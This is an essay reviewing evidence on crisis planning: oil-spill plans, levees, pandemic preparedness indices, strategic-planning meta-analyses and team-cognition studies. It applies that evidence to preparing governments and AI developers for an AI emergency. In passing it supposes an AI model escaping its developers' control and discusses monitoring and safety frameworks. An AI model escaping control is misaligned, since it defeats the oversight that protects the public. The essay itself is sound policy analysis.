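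The plan was much worse on large spills. *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, an Associated Press analysis in The Christian Science Monitor, compares the plan with events. BP had listed walruses and sea otters as local wildlife, though neither lives near the Gulf, and had named as an expert adviser a professor who died four years before the plan came out. The plan put the chance of oil reaching the Louisiana coast within a month at 21 per cent, but a sheen arrived in nine days. It claimed that the combined response could remove 20 million gallons a day, but crews skimmed only a small fraction of the roughly 20 million gallons that leaked in the first six weeks.

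Other companies had made the same promises. In *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010), the chairman of the House energy committee reported that one contractor had written the spill plans of all five major oil companies, and that much of the text was identical. All five relied on the same contractor for equipment and on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, in one Mississippi town. For a blowout that the usual safety systems couldn't stop, four of the plans called only for activating the plan and assembling a team of technical experts. Waxman wanted stricter laws, so he had a reason to make the plans look bad, but ExxonMobil's chief executive conceded at the hearing that the walruses were an embarrassment (Courthouse News, 2010).

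The government had approved BP's plan. The U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) confirmed that the plan met official standards. It also criticised the government's own plans for the Gulf coast, some of which still had sections marked "To Be Developed" after more than a decade of work. Yet much of the preparation helped. Responders told the review team that the standard emergency command system, which they could enlarge as needed, had worked as intended. BP and Coast Guard staff cooperated well, contrary to many press reports.

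The spill is therefore good evidence that a plan can satisfy a regulator without being usable, but weaker evidence that the plan left people worse off than having none. That depends on whether the Department of the Interior would have refused permission, or demanded better equipment, if BP had admitted that it couldn't clean up a large spill in deep water. Clarke doubts it would have been so simple. He thinks the country's need for energy leads everybody to pretend that the risks are controllable, and he would prefer that society discuss them openly, even if it might still choose to take them.

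### Plans that reassure the planners

Planners can also mislead themselves. An unfinished goal tends to stay on a person's mind. In *Consider it done!* (2011), the psychologists E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister tested whether making a plan would have the same calming effect as finishing. Participants who were made to think of goals they had not yet achieved had intrusive thoughts while reading something unrelated, recognised words connected with their goals more readily, and did worse at solving anagrams. These effects disappeared when the researchers let participants make specific plans, although the goals were still unachieved.

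Having a plan helps someone with a long list of errands because it frees attention for other work. The same effect could harm an organisation that needs to keep worrying. A ministry that finishes a contingency plan for an AI emergency may stop thinking about the emergency, even if the plan depends on equipment that nobody has ordered.

Masicampo and Baumeister (2012), in *Committed But Closed-Minded*, argued that a specific plan can also hinder success, because people who commit to one way of reaching a goal become less open to others. Eisenhower, who advised throwing out the plan when the emergency comes, assumed that planners could drop the document and keep what they had learned. But if planning makes them attached to a particular course of action, they may be slower to notice a better one than someone who comes to the problem fresh.

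These results are about individuals pursuing their own goals, and institutions may behave differently. A government department has staff whose job is to criticise plans, but it also has senior people who have defended a plan in public and would be embarrassed to change course. Planners can guard against the problem by working out several quite different responses to the same event, or by asking a colleague who had no part in the plan to look for the point where they should abandon it.

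### Protection that encourages risk

A safeguard can work as designed and still lead people to take more risk. The standard example is a levee, an embankment that keeps a river off its flood plain. Once it has stopped the small floods, the land behind it looks safe and people build there. When a flood overtops the levee, it destroys far more than it would have before they built. Geographers call this the levee effect, and Gilbert White drew attention to the problem in his 1940s work on American floods.

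Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every twenty years on average, or five houses a year. A levee reduces this to one flood a century. If the number of houses stays the same, the average falls to one a year. If it rises to 1,000, the average becomes ten a year, twice the original figure, and all 1,000 flood at once. With fewer than 500 houses, the levee still reduces the average loss. The levee effect therefore matters most when a lot of building follows, and whether it outweighs the protection has to be judged case by case.

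In New Orleans, for example, the federal government began strengthening flood defences after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. Housing spread over low-lying land to the east, and Hurricane Katrina flooded much of that land in 2005. It's difficult to say how much of the housing was built because of the levees, since governments tend to protect places that are already growing. People who build behind a levee also gain cheap land near a city, so the building does harm overall only if they underestimated the remaining danger or if others have to pay for the damage.

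Successful prevention had a similar effect on the Coast Guard. After the Exxon Valdez disaster, American law required much better prevention of oil spills, and large spills became rarer. The Coast Guard's review team found that, as a result, fewer of its people had experience of a large spill, and that there was a perception that the service could manage with fewer resources. Competition from homeland security work and a reorganisation also weakened the spill programme.

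An AI developer could follow the same course. If its monitoring catches every small incident for two years, managers may reasonably let models do more work without supervision, and may move incident staff to other jobs. The company would then be less able to respond just as failures became more serious.

### The index that ranked the United States first

The Global Health Security Index offers an unusually good test of whether formal preparedness matters, because it came out in October 2019, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

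*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index's scores with Covid-19 results in 36 mostly rich countries up to 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases and deaths per million people, the share of patients who had recovered, and tests per thousand people, and then averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th, and the Netherlands, which ranked third in the index, came last. New Zealand did best, though the index had placed it joint 35th in the world. Countries with higher scores tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41.

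The method was crude. Recovery rates made up a quarter of the total, and they were recorded as 124 per cent for New Zealand and less than half of one per cent for the United Kingdom, which must reflect record-keeping. But the United Kingdom also ranked 33rd of 36 on deaths, so its poor result doesn't depend on this error.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) used a larger group of countries and more careful statistics. How soon a country found its first case depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China, and the index added little to the prediction. The index also did not predict deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, but the age of the population did. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths. Scores from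 separate evaluations under the World Health Organization's rules did no better than the index.

Later researchers questioned whether the comparison was fair. Countries with good laboratories and death registries record more of their Covid deaths, so they look worse than countries that miss them. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and the virus kills older people more often. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that the paradox came largely from misclassified deaths, together with older populations and earlier epidemics in the countries that scored well.

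*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows how much the corrections matter. It estimates how death rates 300 days after a country's first case differed with each additional 10 per cent on the index, holding national income constant. Reported death rates were 3 per cent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. After correction for unrecorded deaths, they were 7 per cent lower, though this was still uncertain. After correction for age as well, they were 10 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 19 per cent. At 100 days they were 16 per cent lower, so preparedness may have helped most at the beginning.

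The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55).

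These results make it unlikely that the index measured nothing, but the remaining benefit is modest. Researchers had good reasons for the corrections but chose them after they knew how the pandemic had gone. A modest average benefit is also compatible with a very bad result in the United States, which ranked first and where the White House left a written pandemic playbook unused.

The compilers had warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only about 40. But on 26 February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a White House briefing and pointed out that the United States was first. Nobody can know whether he would have acted sooner without it, but the episode shows how an honest assessment can become reassurance when someone quotes only the flattering part.

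### The complaint against AI safety frameworks

Critics make Clarke's complaint about AI developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies describing the safeguards a company will apply when its models reach given levels of danger. The company writes the policy, usually decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change the policy when keeping it becomes expensive. Some of the safeguards it promises for later levels may not exist yet. Meanwhile, the critics argue, legislators may conclude that the problem is being handled, much as the Department of the Interior accepted that BP was ready.

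The developers reply that nobody yet knows enough to write permanent rules, so a policy they revise as they learn is better than a rigid one. They also argue that a published commitment gives employees and outsiders something to hold the company to.

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up its own research gives some support to each side. Cotra could dispute the company's verdict only because it had written the threshold down, but she had no power to overrule it. The laws in California and New York count against the idea that frameworks have made legislators completely complacent, although both laws leave much to the companies. Whether developers kept to their frameworks when doing so was against their interests is better evidence than the policies' wording.

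### Telling a false plan from a real one

The oil spill plans suggest what a regulator, a journalist or a new employee could check in a plan for an AI emergency:

- The authors admit what they can't handle. BP claimed to be able to deal with 250,000 barrels a day, about six times the highest estimate of the actual flow at the time of the hearing.
- They explain the hardest step. "Assemble a team of technical experts" postpones the problem until the emergency.
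- The resources exist and nobody else is counting on them at the same time. If five AI companies all intend to call the same dozen outside specialists, at most one or two will get help.
- The details fit the place, and the telephone numbers work. An outsider can test this in an afternoon.
- Someone has tried the plan in an exercise that could fail, and the authors changed it as a result.
- Staff can report problems without punishment. Clarke gave aviation as an example of an industry that prepares well, partly because pilots can report dangers anonymously.
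- The plan already costs something. A company that says it will pause in an emergency should have worked out which contracts it would break and who would bear the loss.

Passing the easy checks proves little, because a company could correct every telephone number in a hopeless plan. Failing them is more informative, since people who expected to use the plan would probably have noticed that an expert it lists had died. An admission of what the plan can't do is harder to fake, because it can hurt the company politically and commercially.

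### Where the three views part

People who think plans are futile expect organisations that plan to do no better than similar ones that don't. Those who agree with Eisenhower expect organisations that plan to do better, even when events depart from the plan, because their staff understand the problem and know each other. Those who fear false confidence expect some organisations that plan to do worse, particularly in new situations. Do organisations that plan formally perform better? Do teams that plan together adapt more easily when circumstances change, or do they cling to what they agreed? Do relationships formed before a crisis change its outcome?

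The views also differ on whether the people in charge use a plan once it exists, and whether AI developers have kept to their own policies under pressure. Other open questions are how often people prepare for the wrong crisis, and whether they would do better to build general response capacity than to write plans for particular AI scenarios. The years before ChatGPT made AI a public issue provide one actual case for examining what earlier groundwork achieved. Even if preparation passes all these tests, it must still be more valuable than the safety research the same people could be doing now.

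## Does formal planning improve how organisations perform?

Since at least 1970, management researchers have compared organisations that plan with organisations that don't. Most study strategic planning, in which an organisation analyses its situation, identifies its main issues, and sets goals and plans to deal with them. A strategic plan differs from a contingency plan, and a company can easily have one without the other. But researchers have measured strategic planning in thousands of organisations, and no comparable evidence exists for plans about AI.

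Some early studies of formal planning found significant benefits, while others found none or even slight harm, and many looked at only a few firms. Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. Boyd suspected that the true relationship was stronger, because the studies had measured planning and performance poorly, which tends to hide a relationship.

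### The average and the spread around it

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) pooled 87 correlations between strategic planning and performance from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation was 0.23 (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.27), on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. It did not differ significantly between the public and private sectors, or between the United States and other countries.

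A correlation of 0.2, slightly below this average, can be illustrated with 200 organisations, half of which plan. If they are ranked by performance and split at the midpoint, about 60 of the 100 planners fall in the better half, compared with 40 of the 100 non-planners. The correlation equals the difference between the two proportions, 0.6 minus 0.4, though this is exact only if each organisation either plans or doesn't. If they all plan to varying degrees, and the half that plan more are compared with the half that plan less, the figures are closer to 56 and 44. Even with the wider gap, 40 planners are in the worse half and 40 non-planners are in the better half, so whether an organisation plans is a weak guide to how well it performs. If planning caused the whole difference and harmed no organisation, it moved 20 of the 100 planners above the midpoint.

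The correlation between planning and performance varies widely between studies. George and colleagues calculate that about 92 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation lies between roughly −0.1 and 0.5 in 95 per cent of settings, and below zero in about one in ten. Those who expect planning to backfire in some organisations could therefore be right, even though the average correlation is positive.

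The results vary partly because researchers measure performance differently. Planning was most strongly related to effectiveness (whether an organisation achieves its goals) and least to efficiency (what it achieves for the money). George and colleagues' figures imply that formal planning in American companies has a correlation of about 0.42 with effectiveness and 0.06 with efficiency when one survey supplies all the data. Only five of the 31 studies measured efficiency, but the weak relationship makes sense because planning itself takes staff time and money.

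This is mildly encouraging for people who prepare for the crunch period, because containing a dangerous AI system would matter more to a government than overspending. However, some of the link between planning and effectiveness may come from how researchers measure effectiveness. Planning produces stated goals, which may make it easier for managers to report that they met them.

Seven of the studies measured how widely an organisation involved its staff and other interested parties. Wide participation had a significantly weaker link with performance than formal procedure did, which counts somewhat against the view that planning is valuable because of the people who take part. But these studies measured the results of whole organisations, so they can't show whether the participants learned something that would help them in a crisis.

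### Having a plan and planning well

Much of this research relies on managers' own reports of whether their organisation plans. Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994) showed in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance: More Evidence* how misleading these reports can be. They were replying to Boyd, who had left out their study of 113 large American manufacturers. In that study, 70 firms said they regularly developed a formal corporate plan and 43 said they did not. The two groups earned about the same return on capital.

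Interviewers also spent one to two hours with the planning officer at each firm and collected more than 500 items of information about how it planned. Capon and colleagues used this information to make their own classification of the firms. They found that several firms that had claimed to have a corporate plan did not have one in any serious sense. In 24 firms, headquarters and divisions both made strategic plans for where money and people should go over the long run, and these firms earned 12.0 per cent on capital. In 11 others, the only plans were the divisions' budgets and financial projections, and the return was 9.2 per cent.

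The seven firms that did no long-term planning had the highest average return, 13.2 per cent, but without one very profitable firm the average was 10.4 per cent. By 1991 only two of the seven were still independent, compared with about 70 per cent of the firms with strategic plans. Seven firms are too few to prove anything, and firms that were already strong were probably more likely both to plan well and to stay independent. Capon and colleagues concluded that strategic planning can improve performance but isn't necessary for it.

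The study suggests that people can't judge preparation for the crunch period by counting the companies or ministries that have a plan. Amoo, Lodorfos and Mahtab (2022), in *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research*, also complain that researchers have assessed whether firms can produce a plan, but seldom whether anyone carried it out. If half the plans in a sample were never used, the average effect would understate what a plan achieves when people use it, but it would still be a fair guide to what an organisation can expect from writing one.

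### Why the correlation may mislead

Organisations that do well have money to spend on planners, so performance may cause planning. Godwin's *Civic Engagement and Fiscal Stress in American Cities* offers some evidence of this, reporting that cities made less use of strategic plans during the recession that began in 2007. A researcher who compared rich and poor cities in 2009 might have found that the rich ones planned more, and then credited planning with their good results.

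The bias can also run the other way. Brews and Purohit (2007), in *Strategic Planning in Unstable Environments*, surveyed 886 firms in several countries and found that firms plan more when their surroundings are less stable. If unstable markets are also harder to make money in, comparing firms that plan more with firms that plan less will make planning look less effective than it is.

Managers' ratings are a more serious problem. Most of the 31 studies used the same survey to measure both planning and performance. A manager who is proud of the organisation may score it highly on both, which creates a correlation even if planning does nothing. George and colleagues found that correlations were about 0.16 lower in studies with more than one source of data, such as official accounts as well as a questionnaire. That would reduce the 0.42 for effectiveness to about 0.25.

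Researchers may also fail to publish weak results. George and colleagues ran two statistical tests for this, and only one indicated a significant problem. An earlier conference paper, *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), shows how much it could matter. Across 39 studies of 5,223 firms, planners did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms' results vary). When the paper estimates which studies are missing from the published record and adds them, the difference falls to 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero. In the earlier example, the number of planners in the better half would fall from about 55 to 52. The correction involves guesswork, so the lower figure is no more certain than the higher one.

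George and colleagues argue that their result contradicts many criticisms of strategic planning. The result does make it unlikely that planning usually does serious damage. But they also call for experiments and for data from several sources, which amounts to admitting that the existing studies can't separate the effects of planning from those of other things good organisations do. A positive correlation also wouldn't refute Mintzberg's objection that planners cannot predetermine the future, since a company may benefit from its planners' analysis while its actual strategy comes from elsewhere.

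### Planning in turbulent markets

Most research suggests that formal planning helps organisations more where conditions change faster, even though change can cause plans to fail. In *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2022) pooled 183 samples, 84 of them not included in any earlier review. They corrected for poor measurement and for studies that had recorded planning as a yes or no rather than by degree. Planning was positively correlated with performance, and the relationship was stable over time and across types of planning. It was stronger in large firms than in small ones, in manufacturing than in other industries, and in organisations that faced more uncertainty.

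AI developers are large and face great uncertainty, so two of these three findings favour planning in their case. But Hamann and colleagues warn that the effects they found depend on how researchers measured planning and performance.

*Learning to plan and planning to learn* (Brews and Hunt, 1999) may explain the result on uncertainty. Brews and Hunt studied 656 firms to settle a dispute between supporters of formal plans and those, including Mintzberg, who thought strategy should emerge from a series of small steps. Good planners did both, especially in unstable environments, where firms had better developed planning skills and changed their formal plans more readily. This resembles the disaster researchers' idea of planning as a continuing process, and it may be why planning was still useful to these firms despite the turbulence.

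They also found that firms needed at least four years of formal planning before it was associated with better results. An AI company or ministry that started in late 2026 would reach that point in late 2030, which on many forecasts is too late. The delay might be shorter for an organisation that copied an experienced one. The finding may also overstate the delay, because firms that get nothing from planning are likely to give it up before the fourth year. Still, it suggests that the benefit comes from practice, so a single planning exercise would bring little of it.

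*An Investigation of the Planning-Performance Conundrum in a Dynamic Macroentrepreneurial Environment*, by contrast, reports that strategic planning harmed performance among a group of entrepreneurs, and suggests that they may do better with a vision they revise rapidly. But the sample included only highly successful firms, so it left out the planners and improvisers who failed. Improvising might produce both more spectacular successes and more failures. That may be a good bet for an entrepreneur, but the risk of failure matters more to a government that may have only one chance to deal with an AI emergency.

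### Planning in a sudden shock

Even a market that changes every year is much more stable than a crunch period in which AI capabilities might double within months. Sudden economic shocks are a closer comparison, but there is less evidence on them.

*How did strategic planning help during the economic crisis?* (Wilson and Eilertsen, 2010) reports a July 2009 survey of 190 American managers who worked on strategic planning. Organisations that had used planning to make critical decisions were better able to pursue opportunities for growth during the financial crisis, and those that had relied on it were more confident about the near future. The Association for Strategic Planning sponsored the survey, and the respondents had a professional reason to think well of planning. Wilson and Eilertsen recommend repeating it with executives who have no special interest in the subject. Much of the survey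 measured confidence, and people who think preparation misleads would also expect planning to increase confidence, whether or not it helped.

American cities provide a more modest example from the same recession. Jimenez (2014), in *Smart cuts?*, examined whether strategic planning and performance management helped them target budget cuts instead of cutting every department by the same share, and found that these techniques made a difference. However, cities set budgets over months, and choosing what to cut requires the sort of information that planning supplies, so their problem differs from that of someone who must decide within a weekend whether to switch off an AI system.

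*Management practices and resilience to shocks* (Lamorgese, Linarello and colleagues, 2024) is the best-designed study of a shock, and covers Italian firms during Covid-19. Researchers began asking firms how much they expected their sales to grow in 2020 before the pandemic reached Italy, and kept asking as it spread. This made it possible to compare the gap between well-managed and badly managed firms before and after the shock, which removes any lasting advantage the well-managed firms already had. Expected sales growth fell by 8.3 per cent on average, and a management score one standard deviation higher offset 2.3 per cent, a little over a quarter of the fall. Actual sales confirmed the result. The better-managed firms were also more likely to make a comprehensive set of changes, including more remote work.

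The score covers structured management in general, such as setting targets and monitoring results, and does not isolate planning. None of these firms had to foresee a pandemic to benefit, so the study supports building a capable organisation more than writing plans for particular events. It wasn't obvious beforehand that structure would help. Researchers writing on a World Bank blog pointed out that highly structured firms might decide more slowly in a crisis if their procedures required everyone's agreement or data that did not exist yet. The Italian firms had weeks or months to adjust, and this drawback could be much worse in a faster crisis.

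### What carries over to a crunch period

The research gives some reason to think that formal planning has some value, but weaker reason to think it would help much in a crunch period. Companies earn profits every year and can correct a bad plan. In a crunch period, the most important outcome might be a single event, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, and a slightly better average result may be little evidence of how an organisation would handle its worst week.

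George and colleagues also found no studies that tested strategic planning in systems of several organisations, such as partnerships between government and business. In an AI emergency, companies, regulators and foreign governments might each have an excellent plan that conflicts with the others.

More correlations won't show whether formal planning improves performance, because performance also influences planning. For example, in *Culture, Strategy Formulation, and Firm Performance*, Borrero, Acosta and Medina (2022) reviewed 43 studies and found that formal, analytical approaches were more strongly linked to performance than informal ones, but they deliberately excluded experiments. George and colleagues suggest studying public sector reforms that force some organisations to plan, and comparing how their results change with how results change at organisations the reform left alone. This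 would show whether planning improves ordinary performance, but not whether it helps in a crisis that nobody planned for.

A better test would assign organisations at random. Researchers could recruit hospitals, city governments or electricity companies and have a third of them plan for a named emergency, a third spend the same hours on general crisis training, and a third carry on as usual. Some months later, all of them would face an unannounced simulation of a different emergency, and judges who didn't know which group each belonged to would score how quickly and how well they acted. The researchers would commit in advance to publishing the result. The three views of preparation predict different results for the planners compared with the organisations that carried on as usual. Comparing the planners with the second group would show whether general training was a better use of the hours.

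Such a trial would have to be large. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other performed in the better half, the trial would need nearly 100 organisations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 55 and 45 per cent, it would need about 390 in each group. There are only a few leading AI developers, so the trial would have to use other kinds of organisations. Someone would then have to judge how far, for example, a hospital's response to a simulated blackout resembles an AI company's response to a model that has escaped its control.

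## Do teams that plan together cope better with new situations?

Psychologists can run the kind of experiment on small teams that is missing for companies and ministries. Three or four people can prepare for a task and carry it out in an afternoon, so researchers can randomly choose which teams get extra preparation and which then face unfamiliar conditions. If Eisenhower's argument is right, preparation should still help when the situation is new.

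### How a shared mental model is supposed to work

Around 1990 the psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who worked with military teams, noticed that expert teams often coordinated without talking. They suggested that the members understood the equipment, the task and one another's jobs in similar ways. If a tank's driver and gunner interpret a sign in the same way, each can predict what the other will do and act on it. Talking takes time and attention, so this shared understanding should help most when a team is busiest. Planning together is one way to develop it, because people who discuss who will do what discover where they disagree.

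DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, distinguish this from transactive memory, in which members know different things but everyone knows who knows what. They call both team cognition. An official who can't interpret a model's internal workings, but knows which engineer can, is relying on transactive memory.

Researchers often measure a shared mental model by asking each team member separately to rate how closely pairs of task concepts are related. A computer program turns each person's ratings into a network of linked concepts. Similarity is the overlap between the members' networks, and accuracy is their overlap with a correct network, usually an expert's. Other researchers use questionnaires, which are simpler, but people who agree that they understand each other may be mistaken.

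Team members can have identical mental models that are wrong. For example, two officials might both believe that their ministry can order a company to switch off an AI model, when only a court can give that order.

### From preparation to performance

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat simulator. Pairs with more similar mental models of the task, or of how they should work together, cooperated and performed better. Similarity had no further effect on performance once the researchers accounted for how well each pair cooperated, which fits the theory that shared models help by improving teamwork. But the researchers did not control how similar each pair's models were, so quicker or more motivated students might have done better on everything.

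In *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance* (Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 1999), teams that planned well had more similar mental models, communicated more efficiently when the workload was high, and coordinated better. The study covers every step of the argument, but it doesn't show what happens when the plan no longer fits.

The closest test of this question is Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*. They put 237 undergraduates in 79 three-person tank platoons in a simple simulation. They varied whether teams were trained in how to interact, whether leaders received briefings to pass on, and whether the battlefield was routine or novel. Both kinds of preparation affected members' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance. Mental models and communication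 predicted performance more strongly in novel conditions than in routine ones.

This is encouraging for the view that planning helps even when the plan fails, because the benefit was larger where the teams could rely less on what they had practised. But neither treatment was joint planning. A briefing comes from a superior, and interaction training teaches a team how its members' actions fit together. The "novel" battlefield also still involved a tank battle with the same teammates, vehicles and goal.

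### What the pooled studies add

Across 65 studies covering 3,738 teams, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found an average correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance, after correcting for imperfect measurement. At that strength, about 62 of every 100 teams in the top half for team cognition would also be in the top half for performance. The correlation was 0.44 when someone judged the team's performance and 0.31 when it was measured objectively, such as by the number of targets destroyed. The lower figure is probably the safer guide, since a judge may rate a team higher just because it works together smoothly.

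Team cognition also helped predict performance after accounting for how well members got on and worked together. Those two qualities explained 11.6 per cent of the differences in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent, leaving more than four-fifths unexplained.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that having similar or accurate models correlated less with performance in action teams, such as combat crews (0.25), than in decision-making teams (0.40) or project teams (0.52). They had expected the correlation to be strongest in action teams, in line with the original theory that shared models help because people have no time to talk. Perhaps shared models mainly help people interpret information in the same way, which would be as useful to a committee as to a tank crew. If so, they would suit the crunch period, when much of the work would be making decisions.

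*Planning and performance in teams* (Konradt, Nath and Oldeweme, 2023) is the best summary of the evidence on planning itself. Across 33 samples and 1,885 teams, the average correlation between planning and performance was 0.31, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.20 to 0.42. Performance was more strongly related to the quality of planning than to the amount.

Konradt and colleagues regard 0.31 as a cautious estimate because the correlation was 0.40 in studies with a good chance of detecting an effect and 0.16 in the rest. This reasoning looks doubtful. They seem to have calculated each study's chance from its own result, since their lowest value, 5 per cent, is what that calculation gives for a study that found no effect. Studies that found large effects would then count as having a good chance by definition. The number of teams in a study, which does not depend on its result, had almost no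 relation to the size of the effect.

Shared understanding may account for less than half of planning's benefit. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a correlation of 0.43 between planning activities and team cognition, though from only four studies of 134 teams. Team cognition has an effect of about 0.30 once planning is taken into account. If these figures describe a causal chain, the part of planning's effect that passes through team cognition is 0.43 × 0.30, or about 0.13, out of a total of 0.31. The rest would come from other effects of planning, such as a better division of work, or from good teams being more likely to plan.

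Less encouragingly for AI emergencies, Konradt and colleagues also found that planning was less strongly related to performance when team members depended heavily on each other, and when they had more specialised skills. A response team that needed interpretability researchers, lawyers, security engineers and diplomats would have both features.

### Telling a team to plan

Before a task, a team can set its main course of action (deliberate planning) and prepare backup plans (contingency planning). During the task, it can revise its plan as conditions change (reactive adjustment).

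DeChurch and Haas (2008), in *Examining Team Planning Through An Episodic Lens*, compared deliberate planning, contingency planning and reactive adjustment among 38 teams in a scavenger hunt. Teams randomly assigned to plan first did more deliberate planning than the others, but no more contingency planning or reactive adjustment. Yet reactive adjustment had the strongest relationship with a team's success, followed by contingency planning and then deliberate planning.

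A minister who orders several departments to meet and write a plan may therefore get the least useful kind of planning. A minister who wants backup plans, or practice at changing course, has to ask for them. The ranking of kinds of planning is less certain than the effect of the instruction, because the researchers didn't assign teams to adjust their plans, and a team that is already doing well may have more attention to spare for adjusting. Konradt and colleagues found no clear difference between planning before a task and planning during it.

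Konradt and colleagues cite work in which planning improved a team's performance at first, but too much planning interfered with the task. Mathieu and Schulze (2006), in *The influence of team knowledge and formal plans*, followed 29 student teams through four rounds of a business simulation and found only mixed support for their theory of how formal plans and knowledge help.

### When a shared model is wrong

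A team whose members all misunderstand the situation in the same way may do worse than a team that disagrees, because nobody raises a doubt. Konradt and colleagues cite a study by Santos and colleagues in which very similar mental models could disrupt a team when the models were poor. In pooled results, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that the similarity and accuracy of mental models were about equally related to performance on average, at 0.30 and 0.34. But the estimated range across most settings was wider for similarity (0.05 to 0.54) than for accuracy (0.21 to 0.47), so in some settings similarity was almost unrelated to performance.

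Evidence from real work is also less favourable than the laboratory results. In *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005) surveyed 306 air traffic controllers and compared their answers with the safety and efficiency records of 47 airports. They measured whether controllers agreed on how their positions depended on each other, and on which signs called for which response. Neither kind of agreement was significantly related to safety or efficiency on its own, but the two in combination predicted both. With only 47 airports, the study would have missed a true correlation of 0.2 about seven times in ten, so it doesn't refute the laboratory work. It suggests that agreement on one part of a job may be of little use without agreement on the rest.

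People planning for the crunch period are at particular risk of sharing the same wrong expectations, because many of them read the same forecasts and know each other. If they all wrongly expect the first emergency to be the theft of an AI model, a planning exercise could reinforce that expectation.

Masicampo and Baumeister found that a specific plan can make people less open to alternatives. Planning for several different futures may partly counter this. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players in a laboratory strategy game had to abandon their strategy to succeed. Those who analysed multiple scenarios changed course more readily, partly because the exercise helped them believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) recommends deliberately disrupting teams during practice, so that they gain experience of interacting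 in different ways that they can use in new situations.

### Crews facing a surprise

Nuclear power stations train control-room crews in simulators, where researchers can watch experienced professionals deal with a crisis. *Effects of Adaptive Behaviors and Shared Mental Models on Control Crew Performance* (Waller, Gupta and Giambatista, 2004) studied 14 crews during quiet monitoring, routine work and unexpected events. Better and worse crews behaved much alike during monitoring and routine work, but during unexpected events they differed in how they collected information and built a shared understanding of what was happening.

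The crews did the decisive work during the event, but all 14 were highly trained and knew the plant, its procedures and their own roles. The study compares well-prepared crews with one another, so it can't show how an unprepared crew would have done, or that preparation matters little. It does show that a common background isn't enough, and that a team has to work out together what is going on when the situation changes.

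Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009), in *The benefits of flexible team interaction during crises*, also studied 14 control-room crews (Psych Safety's summary has the same title). The researchers coded what 61 licensed operators said and did during the first 15 minutes of a simulated crisis in a replica of their own control room. The better crews had fewer recurring patterns of interaction, and those patterns were shorter, involved fewer people and had less back-and-forth. The result is compatible with shared mental models, since crews that already understood each other might need less discussion. But it counts against a plan that requires a fixed sequence of consultations.

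Medical teams give similar results. Rotman Insights Hub's *Two essential traits of high-performing teams* describes a simulation in which Marlys Christianson found that the better teams spotted an unexpected problem early, tested solutions quickly and did not let other pressing demands distract them.

According to *Team Adaptiveness in Dynamic Contexts*, airline crews in a flight simulator planned for contingencies more during routine periods than after something had gone wrong. People in a crunch period are also unlikely to do much contingency planning in the middle of an emergency, so they would have reason to do it during any lull.

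### From one team to many

The companies and ministries in an AI emergency would form what researchers call a multiteam system, a set of teams that depend on each other to reach a common goal. DeChurch and Marks (2006) tested 64 such systems, each made up of three teams, in a simulation of battles with F-22 fighter aircraft. Two kinds of leader training each improved leadership and coordination between the teams, and better coordination accounted for the whole effect of leadership on the system's performance. Training a few people who connect the teams may therefore help more than further training inside each team.

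The experiment leaves out the hardest parts of the real problem because its three teams fought on the same side. In an AI emergency, the companies may be competitors, the regulator may later fine one of them, and the governments may suspect each other of exploiting the crisis. They could all understand the situation the same way and still disagree about whose interests come first.

The response to Hurricane Katrina is a more realistic case. *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023) cites an analysis that found failures of communication and coordination among four separate command structures, which probably made the damage and the death toll worse. Each could have understood its own job perfectly and still failed to coordinate with the others.

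*Conditioning team cognition* gives a reason why preparation might be especially useful here. Team cognition matters most when a team has little else to help it perform, such as suitable members, good leadership, a clear structure or helpful technology. An improvised group of companies and ministries would have no common leader and hardly any structure. It would also have the fewest chances to develop a common understanding, and the effort required grows quickly with the number of organisations, since six form 15 pairs and twelve form 66.

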